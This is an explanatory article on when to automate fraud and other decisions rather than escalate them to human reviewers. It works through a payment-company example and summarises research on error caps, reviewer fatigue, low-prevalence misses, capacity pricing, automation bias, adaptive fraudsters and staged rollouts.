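| Dataset | Maximum fraud among approvals | Automated, assuming no change | Human reviews, including audits | Automated, if fraud may rise by 2.5% of the maximum per period |
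|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| ULB-Worldline (card payments) | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
| Elliptic++ (cryptocurrency) | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

The shares of cases automated and reviewed add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated cases. Raising the audit rate can reduce or increase the total number of reviews. In one set of runs on IEEE-CIS, raising it from 5% to 10% cut reviews from 27% to 23% of cases, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. Raising it to 30% increased reviews to 38%.

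The last column matters most for a company thinking of using the framework. On IEEE-CIS, allowing for a rise in fraud of just 0.05 percentage points a day almost eliminates automation. But setting the allowance too low can lead a company to approve automation wrongly. In a simulation where the true error rate was slightly above the maximum, assuming no change led to wrong approval in up to 99.96% of trials, and assuming half the true change did so in up to 61%. Deng found the past data too sparse to choose a useful allowance, so managers have to set it themselves, even though it affects the result more than any other number.

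The audits and delays were also simulated. The datasets contain no real audits or analysts' decisions. The main results assume that outcomes arrive after three periods, or three days for IEEE-CIS and three hours for ULB-Worldline. With the 60-day wait that Stripe used, the evidence would be far older. On ULB-Worldline, automation ranged from about 33% to 96% depending on which cases the random draw selected for audit.

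### Deng's break-even review cost

A cap on the error rate doesn't show that automation saves money. On ULB-Worldline, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments. Deng therefore also calculates the review cost at which automation and reviewing everything cost the same. In the symbols used here, it is

r* = [(1 − β)V₁ − βV₂ + V₃]/(N − H)

N is the number of cases and H the number of human reviews under the automated policy. V₁ is the value of fraud that the system approves, V₂ the value of fraud that it blocks, and V₃ the cost of its wrongful blocks. The numerator is the loss from automation's mistakes compared with reviewing everything, and the denominator is the number of reviews it avoids. Automation is cheaper if a review costs more than r*.

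For policy A, the formula gives (0.9 × $14,000 − 0.1 × $25,000 + $7,500)/10,000 = $1.76. The correct figure is $0.78, because the formula leaves out the $9,805 of legitimate payments that analysts would wrongly block. This omission makes reviewing everything look better than it is.

Deng's average break-even costs for the three datasets are 0.0150, 0.000172 and 0.00670. The unit is the average value of a transaction after a transformation that shrinks large amounts, so readers cannot convert these figures directly into dollars or compare them with a wage. Deng presents them only to show how sensitive the result is to the assumed costs.

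### How many expert judgments automation requires

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, ask how many outputs experts must check before an organisation can safely release a given share without review. In their setting, one AI model writes an answer, and another scores it and suggests corrections, for up to ten rounds. The organisation chooses the score needed for release and the number of rounds allowed. It accepts a combination of these settings only if experts' checks show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the error rate among released answers is below a set maximum.

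The number of checks depends mainly on the margin, the gap between the rule's true error rate and the maximum. It grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many checks. Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this, even if the answers to check are chosen adaptively and the AI can be run any number of times. Running the AI again shows how often answers pass, but not whether experts would accept them. In a simulation with a 10% maximum and a target of automating 90% of tasks, 600 checks were enough when the margin was five percentage points, but 16,300 were necessary when it was one point.

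They also tested the method on questions about financial reports, with a maximum error rate of 5% and 90% confidence. After 1,000 checks, it automated an average of only 2.5% of new questions. After 5,000, it automated 24.17%, with errors in about 1.2% of released answers. The AI had not improved, but there was enough evidence to accept a rule more often. With 1,000 checks, the method accepted any rule in only 3 of 30 trials, while with 5,000 it accepted the same rule in 29. An organisation that saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the AI could do almost none of the work. The "expert" checks were answers from a public benchmark, which the researchers corrected with AI assistance, so the study doesn't measure how long real experts would take or how often they would disagree.

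Trusting the second model's scores alone didn't work. Releasing answers that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 five times in a row automated 76.9% of questions, but 5.72% of the released answers had errors, which exceeded the 5% limit. Requiring three perfect scores in a row met the limit but automated only 1.3% of questions.

The same square law applies to the payment company's saving. If a review cost $9, close to the break-even cost of $9.38, B would save less than $0.04 per payment. The company would need about 310,000 payments to narrow the interval enough to distinguish that saving from zero. Collecting that many just to choose between A and B would rarely be worthwhile, because the wrong choice would cost so little per payment.

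## What changes when a policy goes live

A shadow run measures the saving only under the conditions of the run, however long it lasts. To forecast another $5,380 saving from the next batch, the payment company has to assume that payments and analysts will behave as they did before, even if a different policy is now live. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that relationships measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people respond to the change.

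On the 1,000 payments that B escalates, A's mistakes cost $11,900. B costs $4,000 for reviews, plus $160 for each percentage point of the analyst's miss rate and $184 for each point of her false-alarm rate. The saving from escalation is therefore

$7,900 − $16,000β − $18,400α

With everything else fixed, full automation becomes cheaper than escalation once β, the share of frauds the analyst misses, passes 43.6%. The 80 frauds in the band put β within about seven percentage points of 10%, so sampling error couldn't account for a rate that high. β would reach it only if the analyst's behaviour changed. Smaller changes are enough if both error rates rise. With β at 25%, escalation loses money once α passes about 21%.

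### When nothing depends on the decision

If A is live during the run, the forecast for B relies on analysts who may know that their answers have no effect. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from mammography. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, the radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another. If fraud analysts are similar, a run with A live understates the value of escalation and exaggerates the differences between analysts.

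Later work suggests the opposite. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, gave each of ten expert readers about 200 examinations from that reader's own past work. Agreement with the original decisions was between 0.69 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.77 another group achieved when reading the same images twice under identical conditions. Every reader whose overall performance changed significantly did better in the test than in the clinic. Soh and colleagues note that readers in two earlier studies with the opposite result had extra help in the clinic, such as ultrasound images or computer-aided detection.

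However, the choice of cases may explain part of the improvement. Each set had about ten cancers the reader had found and up to ten the reader had missed, so the selection itself put the clinical score on these cancers close to 50%. A reader who normally finds most cancers would probably do better the second time without any change in behaviour.

The direction of the effect is therefore unclear, so the payment company shouldn't correct its forecast by a fixed amount. If it has to keep A live, it could let a random tenth of the analysts' decisions take effect without telling them which ones, which would give them a reason to treat every payment as real.

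### When bad cases are rare

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw during this period had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

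The setting changed along with the prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But experiments that change only the prevalence show the same pattern. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when targets fell from 50% to 1% of cases.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one (a shift of 1.80 standard deviations) but not significantly worse at telling targets from other items. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

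A more reluctant analyst misses more frauds but also blocks fewer honest customers. If her miss rate rose to 25% and her false-alarm rate fell to 3.75%, the saving would drop from $5,380 to $3,210. The company should therefore not estimate β from a training set in which half the payments are fraudulent. Escalation helps by raising the share of fraud among the payments she reviews, but widening the band would undo some of this benefit.

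The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every case whether they had been right. Fraud analysts often wait weeks to find out, so they may be less affected. Caruso and colleagues note that people shift the opposite way in some classification tasks without feedback, starting to count borderline cases as bad when clearly bad ones become scarce. An analyst who did this would block more honest customers.

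### Tired reviewers

Analysts may also be fresher in a shadow run than in live use. Suppose A is live and, to limit costs, the company has an analyst review only a random 200 of the 1,000 payments that B would escalate. She misses 10% of the frauds and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate payments. If she has to review all 1,000 once B is live, and her error rates rise to 30% and 15% on the other 800, switching to B saves only $1,348.

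*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that accounts for such a decline. It chooses whether to hand over each case based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled in the session. Each handover increases that count, which affects the person's accuracy on later cases. The method learns by trial and error to make as many correct decisions as possible while keeping the share of cases that go to people within set limits.

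The tests of FALCON use simulated people, whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than methods that assume constant human accuracy, whatever share of the cases the AI decided. This shows that allowing for fatigue helps if people tire as the curves assume. The simulation also assumes that a person's chance of error depends only on workload, not on the difficulty of the case, and that everyone recovers fully between sessions.

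At the payment company, a fixed escalation band is wrong for part of the day because the reviewer gets tired. If her error rates rise to 30% and 15% by late afternoon, the lower limit of the band rises from 2.8% to 4.9%. A payment with p = 3% is worth reviewing in the morning, but the system should approve it by late afternoon.

More escalation can even make outcomes worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who checks the actions of an AI coding agent and becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. The fewest dangerous actions got through when 64% to 72% of actions went to the reviewer, rather than all of them. Turan assumed this decline in reliability rather than measuring it, so the result shows only that this is possible.

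### Capacity as a price

Nobody has to wait for a review during a shadow run, so the run doesn't show what happens when escalations arrive faster than analysts can handle them. Suppose the analysts have time for only 400 of the 1,000 payments in B's band, and the company applies A's decision to the rest. Escalation saves about $2,150 if they review 400 at random, but $3,855 if they review the 400 that A would block.

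As with an accurate reviewer, the company can choose which payments to review by adding a surcharge to r until the band is small enough. With a surcharge of $6, a review counts as costing $10, and the band narrows to between 6.1% and 23.1%. The surcharge is the value of the review the analyst could have done instead. If this is the right surcharge and another hour of her time allows ten more reviews, that hour is worth about $60 more than it costs. The company pays $4 per review and gives up the savings on payments nobody has time to review. It doesn't pay the surcharge, so B's bill shouldn't include it.

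Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, derive a price of this kind for a service in which a chatbot tries each task first. Tasks come in several types, and spending more on the chatbot raises its chance of success. Tasks that it fails to resolve join a queue for a human agent, who works on one type at a time. In the long run, the agent must be able to finish tasks of each type at least as fast as they arrive:

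λₖ(1 − pₖcₖ) ≤ μₖρₖ

Here λₖ is the share of tasks of type k, cₖ is the amount spent on the chatbot for each of them, and pₖcₖ is the chatbot's chance of success. The agent spends a share ρₖ of the time on type k tasks and finishes one with probability μₖ in each period of work. The shares ρₖ can't add up to more than 1.

Economists call the price of adding one more task to the queue a shadow price. Under these constraints, it equals the value of one period of the agent's time multiplied by 1/μₖ, the average number of periods the task takes. In the payment example, the $6 surcharge on a six-minute review comes to $1 a minute, so a 12-minute review would carry a $12 surcharge. Adding $8 for the review itself brings the total to $20. No review can be worth more than $15.45, so the system should decide the payment alone while the analysts are busy.

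Montanari and colleagues propose a policy that learns the chatbot's success rates and the agent's speed as it runs, and spends more on the chatbot when the queue is long. They prove that its excess cost, compared with the best policy that knows these figures from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so the excess per task shrinks towards zero. The queue also grows more slowly than the number of tasks. In simulations with invented data, the policy did better than simpler ones. However, the model includes a cost for tasks left unfinished at the end but none for waiting along the way or for wrong answers, and a payment company would have to add both.

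A fixed surcharge also fails when staffing changes from day to day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) instead sets each analyst's workload limit when cases are assigned. Its system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then finds the assignment with the lowest expected error cost within those limits. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives.

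Alves and colleagues also warn against training the model and the escalation rule together, because the model then focuses on the cases it is likely to keep and does worst on those it is likely to hand over. If half the analysts are ill, the model has to decide those cases too.

### Trust in the system

An analyst who sees the system's recommendations may start to copy them after they have usually been right for months. If she copies A's decision on half of the escalated payments and reviews the rest as before, the saving falls to $690. If she copies every decision, the company loses all $4,000 it spends on reviews.

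An analyst who always copied A would miss 31% of the frauds in the band, because A approves 25 of the 80. That is well below escalation's break-even point of 44% with everything else fixed, so her miss rate would not reveal the copying. But her false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 37.5%. The company has to watch both rates, and how often she disagrees with A.

Too little trust also causes errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports 45 cancers that second readers missed in 1,760 readings. In 13 of these cases, an AI system as first reader had correctly marked the cancer, but the second reader dismissed the mark. Seven of these dismissals occurred when the researchers had disclosed the AI's role and six when they had concealed it. Both readers missed the other 32 cancers, either because the second reader relied on the first or because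 the cancers were hard to see.

Trust can also affect how a person responds to a request for help. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. Its supervisor can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of danger. She values a safe retrieval at 430 and a dangerous one at −840, so she expects to gain 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 by letting the robot continue. Even if the robot asked her to check, she would let it continue unless she took the request itself as a sign of danger.

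In Tong's model, the supervisor's beliefs change as she sees outcomes over repeated rounds. A fraud analyst may likewise treat an escalation differently after six months than in the first week, because she has learned that 92% of escalated payments are legitimate. A short shadow run would not show this change.

### Fraudsters and applicants adapt

A shadow run can't show how customers and criminals would react to the policy being tested, because they experience only the live one. A loan applicant who learns which stated income gets approved may report that income. A thief with several stolen cards can find a fixed cutoff by trying payments of different sizes.

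Such changes can favour either policy. Suppose A goes live and thieves learn to make their payments look more ordinary. If 20 of the 55 frauds that A would have blocked now score below its 9.1% cutoff but stay inside B's band, A loses another $4,000. B's costs would not change, so the saving from escalation would rise to $9,380.

If B is live, thieves have a reason to aim for scores below 2.8%, where nobody reviews the payment. Suppose the 25 frauds in the band that A already approves all score below that cutoff. A's costs don't change, but each fraud now costs B $200 instead of an average of $24, so the saving falls by $4,400 to $980. In both cases p is no longer calibrated, and the cutoffs that were right during the shadow run are now wrong.

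### Tasks with several steps

Each payment so far has needed only one decision. In a task with several steps, the first action can change the second question. Suppose the company also handles disputed payments. Policy A refunds the customer at once, while policy B sends the dispute to an analyst, who asks for a receipt. If A is live, nobody asks for the receipt, so we can't learn from the log what the customer would have sent or what B would have done next. If two policies have a 5% chance of choosing differently at each step, they will diverge within six steps in about 26% of cases.

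Pal and Bhattacharya had this problem when they built a simulated agent from a multinational company's purchasing records, which cover 251,734 cases averaging about six events each. At each step, the agent either escalates or takes the action that was most common in similar past situations. The records don't show what would have followed a different action, so the researchers compared the agent's choice with the action actually taken, then moved on to the next recorded situation. This method counts a sensible alternative as a mistake. It also leaves out the consequences of the agent's real mistakes, because the next situation always comes from the original process.

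The same gap affects the cost of review. In Pal and Bhattacharya's formula, this cost depends on how often a case reaches situations that require a person, which depends on the policy's earlier actions. A policy that makes more early mistakes may need more reviews later, and the live policy's log won't contain those additional reviews.

Weighting the records, as the company can do with randomly released payments, quickly becomes impractical as the number of actions in a case grows. If the live policy had a 10% chance of taking each of the six actions that the new policy would take, one matching case would have to stand for a million. Tong avoids the problem by assuming that one action doesn't change the next physical situation, but leaves the general problem open. The company can use a shadow run to compare the policies up to their first disagreement in each case. To find out what happens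 afterwards, it needs a realistic simulation or a random split in which each policy handles its cases from start to finish.

### Staged release and continued audits

Companies usually deal with these uncertainties by releasing the new policy in stages. The company might make B live for 2% of payments, then 10%, then half, and go back if costs rise above a limit set beforehand. At every stage, it would audit a random sample of both automated and reviewed decisions.

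The company can also test the analysts with cases whose answers it already knows. Evans and colleagues, who slipped known cases into radiologists' normal work, suggest using the method as a regular audit. No radiologist in their study reported recognising an inserted case. With 50 invented frauds, the company could measure a miss rate of 10% to within about eight percentage points, which is enough to rule out 44% but not to distinguish 10% from 15%. It should add them slowly, because 50 in one batch would raise the share of fraud among escalated payments from 8% to about 12% and might make the analysts more alert.

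Small stages don't reproduce the workload of a full release. When B handles 2% of payments, it escalates only about 20 per batch, too few to create a queue or tire anyone. The company could instead run B live on every payment for a few randomly chosen days. This would show the effects of queues and tired analysts, but not changes that take months, such as growing trust.

A staged release can also move faster than the evidence arrives. A company that moves to the next stage every week will finish the release before cardholders have disputed all the fraudulent payments from the first stage. And while only 2% of payments go through the new policy, thieves have little reason to learn how to beat it.

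If the company switches to full automation, it also stops seeing what analysts would have decided. It can keep escalating a random 5% of the payments in B's band to find out whether review has become worthwhile again, at a cost of about $200 per batch. But analysts who see only 50 payments per batch may lose some of their skill, so the sample could understate what a full-time team could do.
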